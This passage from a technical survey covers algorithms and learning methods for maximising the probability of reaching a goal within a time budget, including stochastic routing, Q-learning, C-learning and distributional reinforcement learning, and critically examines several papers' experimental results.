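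Their algorithm uses the best policy to find the best fixed route. It first computes the best policy's probability of arriving on time from every junction and for every time budget. It then builds routes road by road from the start. For each partial route, it computes the probability of arriving on time if the driver follows that route to its end and the best policy from there. This probability is an upper bound for every fixed route that begins with the partial route, because a policy can follow any fixed route. The algorithm always extends the partial route with the highest bound, so the first complete route it selects is the best one.

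The search could take exponentially long if the bounds were misleading, but in their experiments it rarely took longer than computing the policy. An earlier algorithm by Nie and Wu needed about half a minute for networks of a few hundred to a thousand junctions. Niknami and Samaranayake's algorithm handles tens of thousands of roads in about the same time, or in less than half a second if the planner prepares the network beforehand. One kind of preparation stores, for each road and each region of destinations, the smallest time budget at which a best policy uses that road, so the planner can ignore the road when the budget is smaller.

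### Decision problems with free actions

Sweeping through the budgets in order requires every action to take some time. Hou and colleagues also allow actions that cost nothing, which can create cycles among augmented states with the same remaining budget. In their example, an agent in state 1 moves to state 2 at no cost with probability 0.4, and otherwise follows a branch that exceeds its budget. From state 2 it succeeds with probability 0.3 and returns to state 1 at no cost with probability 0.7. If x is the probability of success from state 1, then

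x = 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.7x),

which gives x = 1/6. Since x appears on both sides, no order of updates can compute it in one pass, and the algorithm has to repeat the updates until they converge.

Hou and colleagues limit this repetition to the states that need it. They divide the augmented states into groups whose members can all reach one another, and finish each group before moving on to the groups that lead into it. All states in a group have the same remaining budget, because an agent cannot recover budget it has used. If every action uses some of the budget, each group contains one state and no repetition is necessary.

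They tested three versions. TVI-DFS starts from one initial state and budget and considers only what the agent can reach from there. TVI-DP works backwards from the goals and finds the best policy for every initial state and every budget up to a limit, which is useful if the deadline may change. TVI-Bidirectional searches from both ends and joins the two policies at half the budget, and its running times usually fell between those of the other two. The table gives running times in seconds for TVI-DFS, TVI-DP and value iteration when the budget equals the lowest expected cost. The first row is for random problems with 10,000 states and one goal, and the others are for tasks from a 2011 planning competition. The times for value iteration exclude the time needed to build the augmented problem.

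| Problem | Value iteration | TVI-DFS | TVI-DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one goal | 477.7 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| Elevators | 53.6 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Game of Life | 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Traffic | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Skill Teaching | 3.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| SysAdmin | 223.8 | 26.9 | 480.1 |

TVI-DFS was faster than value iteration in all eight competition tasks, but at this budget TVI-DP was slower than value iteration in five of them, although Hou and colleagues conclude that both are faster. TVI-DP works backwards from the goals, and it has far more to do in these tasks because they have a fixed number of steps and every state at the last step counts as a goal. It also lost its advantage over TVI-DFS on random problems with 100 goals. TVI-DP still solves a broader problem than TVI-DFS or value iteration, so a planner who needs results for many budgets may prefer it even where it is slower.

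### NP-hardness and pseudo-polynomial time

All these algorithms build a table with an entry for each possible budget, and complexity theory explains why this is hard to avoid. Xu and Mannor set out to prove in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that maximising the probability of reaching a target return is NP-hard. No algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

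Their proof translates the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items has a total weight of at most W and a total value of at least V, into a decision process. The agent considers the items one at a time. Skipping an item earns nothing. Taking an item of value v and weight w earns v, but the agent survives with probability only 2^(−w) and otherwise suffers a loss so large that it can't reach V. The probability of surviving every item taken is therefore 2^(−total weight), so the agent can collect at least V with probability at least 2^(−W) exactly when such a selection exists.

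The same construction works for deadlines. Suppose a driver must pass three obstacles. Detours around them take 6, 5 and 4 minutes. Driving straight through takes no time but succeeds with probability only 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, and failure ends the trip. With a budget of 6 minutes, the best plan is to go around the first obstacle and through the other two, which succeeds with probability 1/16. Going around only the second or only the third gives 1/32. The driver is solving a knapsack problem with item values 6, 5 and 4 and weights 3, 2 and 2, and must save at least 9 of the 15 detour minutes.

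The proof has a gap, because the translation can be far longer than the original problem. Writing a weight w in binary takes about log w digits, but writing the probability 2^(−w) takes about w digits. This matters because knapsack is hard only when the numbers are very large. Using survival probabilities of 2^(−w/W), rounded to enough digits, repairs the proof. The agent then survives with probability at least about one half exactly when the total weight is at most W, and the number of digits needed grows only with the logarithms of W and of the number of items.

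Xu and Mannor also give an algorithm that runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers rather than in their number of digits. It uses a table with an entry for each combination of state and total reward so far. If an episode has n steps and each reward is a whole number between −K and K, about 2nK totals are possible, so the table has about 2nK entries per state. Expressing a one-hour budget as 3,600 seconds instead of 60 minutes adds only six binary digits to the problem description but makes the table 60 times as long. The table's length is usually manageable for deadlines in minutes or seconds, and the number of states is often the bigger obstacle.

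Rewards that aren't whole numbers can be rounded to a grid of width ε/n, where n is the maximum number of steps. The resulting policy is at least as likely to reach the target V as any other policy is to reach V + ε. For example, if a trip has at most 10 roads and the planner chooses ε = 1 minute, the grid width is 6 seconds. With a 30-minute budget, the computed policy is at least as likely to be on time as the best policy would be with 29 minutes.

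Later results show that the problem is probably harder than any problem in NP. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study budget conditions that can combine several inequalities, such as a total cost between 20 and 30 or above 50. The problem is to decide whether the probability of meeting such a condition exceeds a threshold. Even with a fixed policy and no cycles in the process, this is complete for PP, a class that contains every problem in NP. If the agent also has choices to make, it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the process can also have cycles, it is complete for exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP.

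*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* uses the same work to show that the problem is PSPACE-hard for a single budget. It also gives an algorithm for meeting several requirements at once, such as arriving within 30 minutes at least half the time and within 60 minutes at least 95% of the time. The algorithm adds a running total to the state for each quantity that has a limit. With a time limit of 60 minutes and a fuel limit of 100 units, each junction has about 6,200 combinations of totals. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and in the largest limit, but exponential in the number of quantities. If all requirements concern the same destination, the running time is polynomial in the number of requirements.

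These algorithms rely on costs never being negative, which means a run that exceeds a limit has failed permanently. If costs can be positive or negative and there are four quantities to track, no algorithm can solve every case. The proof uses the running totals as the counters of a simple computer, so that a policy meets the requirements exactly when the computer runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide such questions in general.

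### What samples can guarantee

A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities, and whether it can be sure of finding a nearly optimal policy depends on whether the task has a deadline. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves this for goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter the unsafe region".

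Yang, Littman and Carbin ask when a learning algorithm can guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's success probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples must be enough in every environment and may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that such an algorithm exists exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has met the goal. This is true of "reach the goal within 20 steps" but not of "eventually reach the goal", because a run that hasn't arrived yet might still do so.

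A small example shows the difficulty. An agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, while the other leads to a dead end with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. The agent doesn't know which is which. Without a deadline, repeating the right action is certain to succeed and repeating the wrong one is certain to fail. Until the agent has seen at least one of the two outcomes, it can only guess. It sees neither in N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, and a guess is then wrong half the time. To reduce the probability of a wrong choice to δ, it needs

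N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 5%, this is 22 attempts if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can never be sure it has tried often enough.

Now suppose the agent has a deadline of 20 steps and we accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points. If p is below 0.0025, even the right action succeeds within 20 steps less than 5% of the time, so a wrong choice loses less than 5 points. If p is 0.0025 or more, 920 attempts are enough by the same formula. The agent can therefore stop after 920 attempts whatever p is. More generally, an event with probability at most p per step happens within b steps with probability at most bp, so events too rare to show up in the samples can have only a small effect before the deadline. Rare events are more likely to occur before a longer deadline, so the agent may need more samples.

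Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. They proved only that, for tasks without a deadline, no fixed number of samples is enough in every environment, so agents may still succeed at such tasks. A guarantee is possible again if, for example, the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. Alternatively, the algorithm can report a bound on how far its policy is from optimal, although in the worst case this bound is useless.

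### Goals without a deadline

Some requirements have no natural deadline. For instance, a patrol robot may have to keep returning to its charging station forever. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed how to train ordinary algorithms on such goals. The method combines the environment with an automaton, a simple machine that follows the run and marks certain transitions as progress. For the robot, these could be its returns to the charging station. A run meets the requirement if it contains infinitely many marked transitions.

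No agent can observe infinitely many events, so Hahn and colleagues add an artificial final state. Each marked transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is just below 1, and the agent maximises the probability of reaching that state. A run with infinitely many marked transitions is certain to end there. A run with only k marked transitions ends there with probability 1 − ζ^k, although its correct value is 0. This error is at most k(1 − ζ), so it vanishes as ζ approaches 1.

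They prove that every ζ above some threshold gives a policy that is optimal for the original requirement. In their proof, it is enough that

(1 − ζ) f < Δ,

where f is the largest expected number of marked transitions before a run settles into its long-term behaviour, and Δ is the difference in success probability between the best policy and the next best. Both depend on the environment, so an agent that doesn't know the environment can't calculate a safe ζ. If some policy is certain to succeed, any ζ works in theory.

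An experiment shows that a high ζ can matter even then. The agent chose between two chains of states. Every transition in the first chain was marked, but it ended in failure, while the second had no marked transitions until it ended in success. With ζ near 0, the learned values of the two chains were almost equal, so the agent chose at random and succeeded half the time. Above a certain ζ, the agent could tell them apart and always succeeded. The learned value of the failing chain fell to its correct value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. For a chain with 20 marked transitions, the formula gives a value of 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999.

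The method gives the right reward, but rare transitions remain a problem. In the example with two actions, an agent that reaches the goal could take marked transitions there forever, so every ζ gives the correct success probabilities of 1 and 0. The agent still has to discover which action leads to the goal, which takes as many samples as before. Yang and colleagues classified Hahn and colleagues' method as one of the approaches that weaken the objective to make learning easier.

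### Several timing conditions in one task

A task may also have several deadlines and minimum waiting times. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces timed reward machines for such tasks. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks the agent's progress and determines its rewards. The timed version adds clocks, which transitions can test or reset. The agent chooses both an action and how long to wait before taking it. In one example, a taxi must pick up a passenger before a clock passes 14, and earns more if it drives slowly.

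If time is measured in whole units, the augmented state consists of the ordinary state, the state of the machine and the reading of each clock. Readings above the largest number that appears in any condition are interchangeable, so the algorithm stores them as one value. A taxi task with 500 ordinary states and a six-state machine has 51,000 augmented states. Roy and colleagues show that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

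With continuous time, there may be no best policy. If a reward requires a delay of more than 0 and the penalty grows with the delay, the agent can always do better by choosing a shorter delay. Roy and colleagues therefore look for policies within ε of the best achievable value. Dividing time into small units is one way to do this, but the number of states grows quickly. Their alternative stores which whole number each clock is close to and whether the clock is above or below it, because the best moments to act are usually just before or just after a condition changes. For the same taxi task, this gives 1.4 million augmented states, of which the agent visited only 3,148 during training.

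Reusing each observed move with other clock readings and delays can speed up learning. The clocks don't affect where the taxi goes, so one move also shows what would have happened if it had started earlier or later. Averaged over 10 runs, this reuse raised the rewards and shortened the episodes in both the taxi task and a task on a slippery frozen lake.

Roy and colleagues maximise discounted reward rather than the probability of meeting all the timing conditions. Earlier work on timed specifications came closer to the on-time probability by giving a reward of 1 if a run met the whole specification and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues compared the two designs on a task in which a taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, visit a green zone within the next 15 and reach the destination within 15 more. The agent with a single final reward failed to learn the task reliably,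 while the agent with extra rewards for each stage learned to complete it.

They describe the two specifications as equivalent, but rewards for partial progress can change which policy is best. Suppose completing each of the three stages gives a reward of 1, without discounting. A policy that always completes two stages and never the third has an expected return of 2. A policy that completes all three half the time, and otherwise fails at the first, has an expected return of 1.5, although only this policy ever finishes the task. To maximise the probability of success, a designer can instead reward progress through potential-based shaping, using a potential that depends on the state of the machine and the clocks.

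## Learning on-time probabilities with Q-learning

Exact planning requires knowing the probability of every possible travel time. Q-learning instead uses each trip to improve Q(s, a, b), its estimate of the highest on-time probability achievable after taking action a in state s with remaining time budget b.

### One update

Take the midpoint of the two-leg trip described earlier, with 20 minutes left. The fast road takes 8 minutes with probability 0.7 and 25 minutes with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know this. Suppose that its current estimate for the fast road is 0.5. It takes the road, observes the travel time and moves its estimate part of the way towards a target y:

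Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α [ y − Q(s, a, b) ].

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate towards the target y. If the road takes 8 minutes, the agent is on time and y is 1, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If the next trip takes 25 minutes, y is 0 and the estimate falls to 0.495. The targets average 0.7, the true on-time probability, so the estimate eventually fluctuates around 0.7. It settles there if α shrinks at a suitable rate.

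The first leg doesn't end the trip, so its target is the best estimate for the next augmented state:

y = maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, b − τ).

If the first leg takes 10 of the 30 minutes, the agent looks up its estimates for both roads at the midpoint with 20 minutes left. If these are 0.68 for the fast road and 0.97 for the slow one, the target is the larger estimate, 0.97, with no reward added and no discount applied. If the estimates are stored in a table, the trip changes only the entries for the augmented states and actions it included.

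Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates tends to make the target too high. Suppose two roads each have an on-time probability of 0.7, and each estimate is independently 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chance. The higher estimate then averages 0.75. Double Q-learning reduces this error by choosing the action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another.

*Enhanced Q-Learning Approach to Finite-Time Reachability with Maximum Probability* (Fan, Ni and Li, 2023) lists conditions under which the estimates converge to the correct values. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, the rewards must have finite variance, and the learning rates must shrink, but not too fast. Without discounting, every policy must also reach a terminal state, which a deadline counted in steps guarantees.

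They study models of gene regulation in which each component is either on or off. The reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, so a policy with on-time probability P has value 2P − 1. A model with 9 components and a deadline of 8 steps has 4,608 combinations of state and time. One with 28 components and a deadline of 9 steps has 2.7 billion, so their program adds a row to the table for a combination only when the agent first reaches it.

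Fan and colleagues also found that an agent learned faster for an 8-step deadline if it started from the finished table for a 7-step deadline. Their table records the steps already taken, so a later deadline can change the correct value in any row. If the table recorded the steps left instead, the old values would stay correct, and the agent would only need to learn the combinations it hadn't met.

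### Road networks and continuous time

Cao and colleagues applied Q-learning to routing in 2017. They used the augmented state and the exact reward without discounting, so the Q-values are on-time probabilities. They first tested a table of Q-values on a grid of 20 × 20 junctions with travel times in whole seconds. Each road had 200 sample travel times, with a standard deviation of about 30% of the mean.

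Accuracy here is the share of cases in which a method found the best fixed route, meaning the one that was on time most often in the sample data. Across 100 pairs of origins and destinations and several deadlines, Q-learning found it every time. An earlier method that approximately minimises the number of late trips found it in about 95% of cases. Choosing the route with the lowest mean time found it in about 88%, as did a method that adds a penalty for variance. The mean-time route did this well partly because roads with short mean times also had little variation.

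A table would be too large for real road networks, so they trained a neural network to estimate the value of each junction. Its inputs are the time left and the means and standard deviations of the travel times on several of the shortest routes to the destination. Because these inputs describe the destination indirectly, one network can serve many destinations. Training starts from a rough guess that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the time left increases, and equals 0.5 when the time left matches the lowest mean travel time.

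This version is closer to the exact methods than to learning from trips. In each round, the program goes through every junction, averages the current estimates over samples of the next road's travel time, and trains the network on the results. It needs sample travel times for every road, but doesn't have to store a value for every possible amount of time left.

The largest network, Beijing, had 129,607 junctions and 294,868 roads, with travel times taken from taxi journeys. The Munich network had 51,517 junctions and used measured vehicle speeds, while the Singapore network had 6,476 junctions and used artificial travel times. The method found the best fixed route in around 95% of cases, more often than the competing methods at every deadline. In nearly all cases, its route had an on-time probability within 2% of the best. Maps this large have too many routes to list, and Cao and colleagues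 don't explain how they identified the best one.

After training, finding a route in Beijing took 1.2 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds for the method that approximately minimises late trips. The network also stayed accurate as traffic changed. When it was trained on one Monday's morning peak in Munich and tested on the same hours seven weeks later, its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.1%.

The accuracy figures are for a route chosen before departure, although the Q-values assume the driver can change route on the way. To choose the route, the program subtracts each road's mean travel time from the budget before choosing the next road. In the two-leg trip with 30 minutes, the first leg averages 15 minutes, so the program would plan the second leg as if 15 minutes remained, and the slow road would seem certain to be on time. Committing to that road gives an on-time probability of 0.50,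 compared with 0.70 for the best fixed route and 0.85 for the value at the start, with route changes allowed. A driver should therefore check the Q-values again at each junction, using the actual time left.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2020) extended this work in *Using reinforcement learning to minimize the probability of delay occurrence in transportation* and again reported better results than other methods on the three cities' networks.

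### C-learning

Naderian and colleagues applied on-time probabilities to robot control in C-learning. Its network estimates C(s, a, g, h), the probability of reaching goal g from state s within h steps if the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The update is the one described above, with the goal as an extra input.

The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy between its estimate C and the target y:

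−[ y log C + (1 − y) log(1 − C) ].

If the targets for one input average 0.7, the average cross-entropy and the average squared error are both lowest at C = 0.7. Naderian and colleagues prefer cross-entropy because a target based on one observed outcome gives an unbiased estimate of it, but makes the squared error too large on average. The excess is the variance of the target, which doesn't depend on the current estimate. The average direction of the update is therefore unbiased with either loss, as long as the targets come from a separate, temporarily fixed copy of the network, as they do in C-learning.

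Cross-entropy also lets the network correct confident mistakes much faster than squared error when the final layer uses a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the estimate is 0.01 and the target is 1, the learning signal at that layer is about 50 times as strong with cross-entropy.

During training, the program chooses a horizon h for each stored step. The paper describes a preference for short horizons early in training, which makes sense because the value for h steps depends on the value for h − 1. The printed formula does the opposite. It gives horizon h a weight of

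h^(−κn/N),

where n is the current episode, N is the total number of episodes and κ is 3 in most of the experiments. All horizons have equal weight at the start. By the end, a horizon of 1 has 8 times the weight of a horizon of 2. Whichever version the program used, it learned a robot-arm task in about half the time needed when it kept the horizon recorded with each step.

In a simulated frozen lake, C-learning's policy changed with the horizon. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, and falling into a hole ends the episode. C-learning took the direct path and risked the holes when it had 6 steps, the minimum for reaching the goal, but went around them when it had 24. The two comparison methods each learned only one path. But C-learning didn't always find the safe path, and Naderian and colleagues suspect this was because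 the agent explored the direct path more often.

For the other tasks, the agent chose its own horizon. It picked the shortest one whose estimated probability was at least a set fraction, such as 90%, of the highest estimate at any horizon. Because it repeated this choice in every state, the losses can compound. Four choices that each give up 10% would leave 66% of the original probability.

The table compares C-learning with two other methods. Hindsight experience replay (HER) trains a discounted Q-function partly on goals that past runs happened to reach, and goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) imitates the actions that led to those goals. In the Dubins' car task, a simulated car with a limited turning angle has to drive around walls. The other tasks are moving a block with a robot arm and turning a pen with a robot hand. The results are averages over five random seeds.

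| Task | Method | Goals reached | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins' car | C-learning | 86.2% | 16.5 |
| | GCSL | 79.7% | 32.6 |
| | HER | 51.3% | 20.1 |
| Robot arm | C-learning | 99.3% | 8.5 |
| | HER | 98.3% | 8.9 |
| Robot hand | C-learning | 39.8% | 7.7 |
| | HER | 22.0% | 15.0 |

C-learning reached the most goals in every task. It beat HER by a wide margin on the car and hand tasks, but GCSL came closer on the car task, though its results varied considerably between seeds. Path lengths are harder to compare because they exclude failures, so a method that reaches only nearby goals appears fast. None of these figures gives the probability of reaching a goal by a chosen deadline.

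Naderian and colleagues also trained a version that takes a discount factor as input instead of a horizon. It reached only 30.2% of the goals in Dubins' car, with 86% of the easy goals and 2% of the hard ones. They drew the discount factors uniformly between 0 and 1, which put this version at a disadvantage because only one in ten was above 0.9. A goal 20 steps away has a value of 0.12 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 0.000001 at 0.5. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a discounted method would do if trained mainly on factors close to 1.

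*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives a different reason for keeping the horizon during training. It describes two recorded runs that lead from one state to another, one in a single step and the other in three. If the second state has a value of 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and there are no rewards on the way, the first state's value should be 0.99 based on the shorter run and 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 based on the longer one. A value function that doesn't take the number of steps as an input can't fit both. The method uses this input in training, but its final policy doesn't. It maximises discounted return rather than on-time probability.

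### Tolerance for estimation errors

Naderian and colleagues argue that C can be less accurate than a discounted Q-function and still lead to the right action. In their example of a 5-step and a 7-step trip, described earlier, the discounted values differ by only 0.019, so errors must stay below about 0.009 to guarantee the right choice. With 5 steps left, errors in C are harmless if they stay below 0.5.

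This argument assumes that every move succeeds. Suppose instead that each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The goal is five squares away, and the agent can move towards it or away from it. The table gives the on-time probability for each first move if the agent then always moves towards the goal.

| Steps left | Towards the goal | Away from the goal | Difference |
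|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 0% | 32.8 points |
| 6 | 65.5% | 6.6% | 59.0 points |
| 8 | 94.4% | 63.2% | 31.2 points |
| 10 | 99.4% | 92.8% | 6.6 points |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 points |

The discounted values of the two moves still differ by 0.019. C therefore tolerates errors about 30 times larger with 6 steps left, but its advantage is gone by 12 steps. When outcomes are random, there may also be no horizon with a wide gap. For example, two routes may have on-time probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79 at the deadline that matters, so errors of 0.005 are enough to hide the better one.

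A narrow gap also means that a single wrong choice does little harm. With 12 steps left, moving away from the goal lowers the on-time probability by less than one percentage point. But small losses can add up over a long episode. If every estimate is within ε of the correct value, each choice can lower the on-time probability by up to 2ε, so a policy can lose up to 2bε over b steps. With 20 steps and errors of 0.01, that is up to 40 percentage points.

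The experiments provide little evidence about random transitions. Dubins' car is deterministic, and Naderian and colleagues link C-learning's tolerance for errors to its strong results in deterministic environments. They show the agent's most likely paths for the frozen lake, where moves are random, but no success rates.

### Farhi's grid experiments

Farhi tested Q-learning on a 5 × 5 grid with budgets of up to 30 time units. Each road had a mean travel time of 1 to 5 units and a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.5. The main settings specify 20 million training episodes, but according to an appendix, the probabilities stabilised after 40 to 60 million. For trips from the corner farthest from the destination, the learned on-time probability was below 0.5 for budgets of up to 20 units and close to 1 for budgets of 23 units or more.

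The learned policy depended on the time left. At node 12, the centre of the grid, the agent moved down when less than about 17 time units remained and right when more remained. Farhi interprets this as a switch from a shorter, riskier route to a longer, more reliable one, but gives no on-time probabilities for the two moves. From node 6, which is two roads farther from the destination, the probability of arriving on time was close to 1 with 18 units left. Both moves from node 12 may therefore have been almost certain to succeed with 17 units left, in which case a small estimation error could have caused the switch.

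The road times also vary too little for speed and reliability to conflict often. A direct trip from corner to corner uses 8 roads, so the standard deviation of its total time is at most 0.5 × √8 = 1.4 units. A route that is several units faster on average than another is therefore also more reliable at almost any budget. A policy that minimises mean time might have done nearly as well, but Farhi doesn't test one.

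Farhi illustrates the trade-off between time budget and reliability with a curve on which the on-time probability rises from 0.36 to 0.84 as the budget grows from 80 to 90 units. He describes this as a trip between opposite corners of the 5 × 5 grid, but the training budgets for that grid end at 30, so the curve can't be a result of the experiment as described.

For larger grids, Farhi replaced the table with a deep neural network, which he trained using double Q-learning on a workstation running 30 simulations in parallel.

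| Grid | Maximum budget | Training steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 28.8 million | 44 minutes |
| 20 × 20 | 80 | 58.4 million | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 40 × 40 | 160 | 250.0 million | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| 50 × 50 | 200 | 517.6 million | 9 hours 53 minutes |
| 60 × 60 | 240 | 800.5 million | 16 hours 32 minutes |

These figures show that training on a 60 × 60 grid is feasible, but not that the policies are good. For the 50 × 50 grid, Farhi also reports that episodes became shorter and the average road time fell, but both would also happen if the agent were learning to minimise travel time. He gives no on-time probabilities for the large grids and doesn't compare the results with an exact solver or a mean-time policy.

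A modern laptop could have solved the problem exactly, up to rounding, in seconds. The 60 × 60 grid has 14,160 one-way roads. In steps of 0.1 units, a budget of 240 has 2,400 steps, and nearly all of a road's possible travel times fall within about 40 steps. The full calculation therefore takes about 1.4 billion multiplications.

The learned values on large grids aren't on-time probabilities either, because Farhi trained with a discount factor of 0.99. A trip between opposite corners of the 60 × 60 grid uses at least 118 roads, so even a guaranteed on-time arrival would have a value of only about 0.31. If the program followed the printed pseudocode for routing, it also counted some late arrivals as successes.

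### Comparisons by on-time probability

In *Learning Graph-Indexed Trajectory Patterns for Stochastic On-Time Arrival Routing*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the on-time probabilities of several methods, which the earlier routing studies had not measured. They used two standard road networks, Sioux Falls with 24 junctions and Anaheim with 416. The simulated travel times were correlated, so a delay on one road could help predict the time on another.

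Their own method uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to choose each road from the time left and the travel times of all the roads driven so far. The methods they compared it with included Cao and colleagues' Q-learning method from 2020, two methods based on dynamic programming, and an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside a value estimate. The budgets in the table are multiples of the lowest mean travel time.

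| Network | Budget | Transformer | Q-learning | Actor-critic | Better dynamic-programming method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 0.95 | 43.1% | 38.1% | 39.3% | 40.2% |
| | 1.00 | 52.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| | 1.05 | 67.0% | 63.1% | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| Anaheim | 0.95 | 30.2% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 26.5% |
| | 1.00 | 54.4% | 53.4% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| | 1.05 | 79.6% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 78.7% |

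The transformer did best throughout, but on Anaheim its lead over the next-best method was only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. Q-learning beat both dynamic-programming methods on Anaheim and at the largest budget on Sioux Falls. This is possible because dynamic programming on junctions and remaining time assumes that travel times are independent, and here they are correlated.

The table has no column for the route with the lowest mean time, but at a budget of 1.00, which equals that mean, the route is on time in about 50% of trips. This is because the simulated times have a joint normal distribution, apart from a small minimum travel time, so a fixed route's total time is above or below its mean about equally often. On Sioux Falls, none of the earlier methods beat this 50%, and Q-learning was slightly below it. On Anaheim, Q-learning beat it by about 3 percentage points.

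Wang and colleagues attribute the transformer's lead to its use of past travel times. On a small test network where one shared road leads to two alternatives, a driver following a rule based on the shared road's travel time arrived on time in 52.9% of trips, compared with 49.9% for a fixed choice. The advantage disappeared when the travel times were independent. But the driver has used only one road before choosing, so the driver can tell from the remaining budget how long it took. A Q-learning agent that trains on whole trips could learn the same rule without a record of past roads.

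On longer trips, the remaining budget gives only the total time spent, so details of the roads already travelled can add information. But removing the transformer's history component lowered the on-time probability on the Sioux Falls network by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, while the transformer's lead over the best competing method was 2.8 to 3.3 points. Most of that lead must come from something else, such as differences in how well the methods were trained.

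These experiments show that agents can learn policies that change with the remaining time, and that such policies sometimes beat the alternatives tested. They don't show how close the policies come to the best possible on-time probability. Researchers could measure this on a network with independent travel times, where exact planning gives the best probability for each time budget. They could compare that probability with the results of deadline-based and discounted Q-learning agents and a mean-time policy. The agents would also need to learn from a limited number of trips, since the routing methods here trained on simulated or stored travel times that a planner could have used directly.

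## Learning the whole distribution of arrival times

The methods described so far learn a separate on-time probability for each remaining budget. An agent can instead learn the whole distribution of the arrival time T, which gives the on-time probability for every deadline. For the highway in the first example, this probability is 0.8 for a 30-minute budget and 1 for a 45-minute one. But each distribution describes arrival times under a single policy, and a policy that is good for one deadline may be poor for another.

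### Distributional reinforcement learning

An ordinary value function stores the average return from each state, while distributional reinforcement learning stores the full distribution of the return. Let Z(s, a) be the random return after taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy. Without discounting, Z(s, a) has the same distribution as

R + Z(s′, a′),

where R is the next reward, s′ the next state and a′ the policy's action there. For a traveller, the time from here is the time for the next road plus the time from the next junction.

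Suppose the traveller on the two-leg trip always takes the fast road. The time from the midpoint is 8 minutes with probability 0.7 and 25 with probability 0.3. Adding a first leg of 10 or 20 minutes gives a total of 18, 28, 35 or 45 minutes, with probabilities 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. This policy meets a 30-minute deadline with probability 0.70 and a 35-minute deadline with probability 0.85.

The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so programs store an approximation of fixed size. One common choice keeps N equally likely values placed at quantiles of the distribution. Another uses a fixed grid and splits each outcome's probability between the two nearest grid points, which can misstate the chance of meeting a deadline. On a grid of whole minutes, a trip that always takes 30.1 minutes is stored as 30 minutes with probability 0.9 and 31 minutes with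 probability 0.1, so it appears to meet a 30-minute deadline 90% of the time although it always misses.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) bounds the error of the quantile version when the environment is known and the policy is fixed. The error is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. With N quantiles, episodes of H steps and returns in an interval of length Δ, this distance is at most HΔ/(2N). In a test with 70 steps and 1,000 quantiles, the actual error was about half the bound. The error in the average of a function of the return is at most the Wasserstein distance times the function's steepest slope.

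This gives no guarantee for the on-time probability, because that probability is the average of a function that jumps from 1 to 0 at the deadline. If an arrival time moves from 30 to 30.1 minutes, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 minutes, but the probability of meeting a 30-minute deadline falls from 1 to 0.

Replacing a distribution with N quantiles changes the probability of meeting any deadline by at most 1/(2N), and adding travel times or averaging over next states can't increase the largest such error. The error after H steps is therefore at most H/(2N), which is 3.5 percentage points for 70 steps and 1,000 quantiles. This bound doesn't include the additional errors from training a neural network on samples.

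### Acting on another policy's distribution

Many distributional algorithms choose the action with the best mean, as Bellemare, Dabney and Munos did in 2017, so they learn the distributions of a policy trained for the mean. An agent can reuse these distributions for a deadline by choosing, at each step, the action with the highest on-time probability. This can improve on the original policy without finding the best one.

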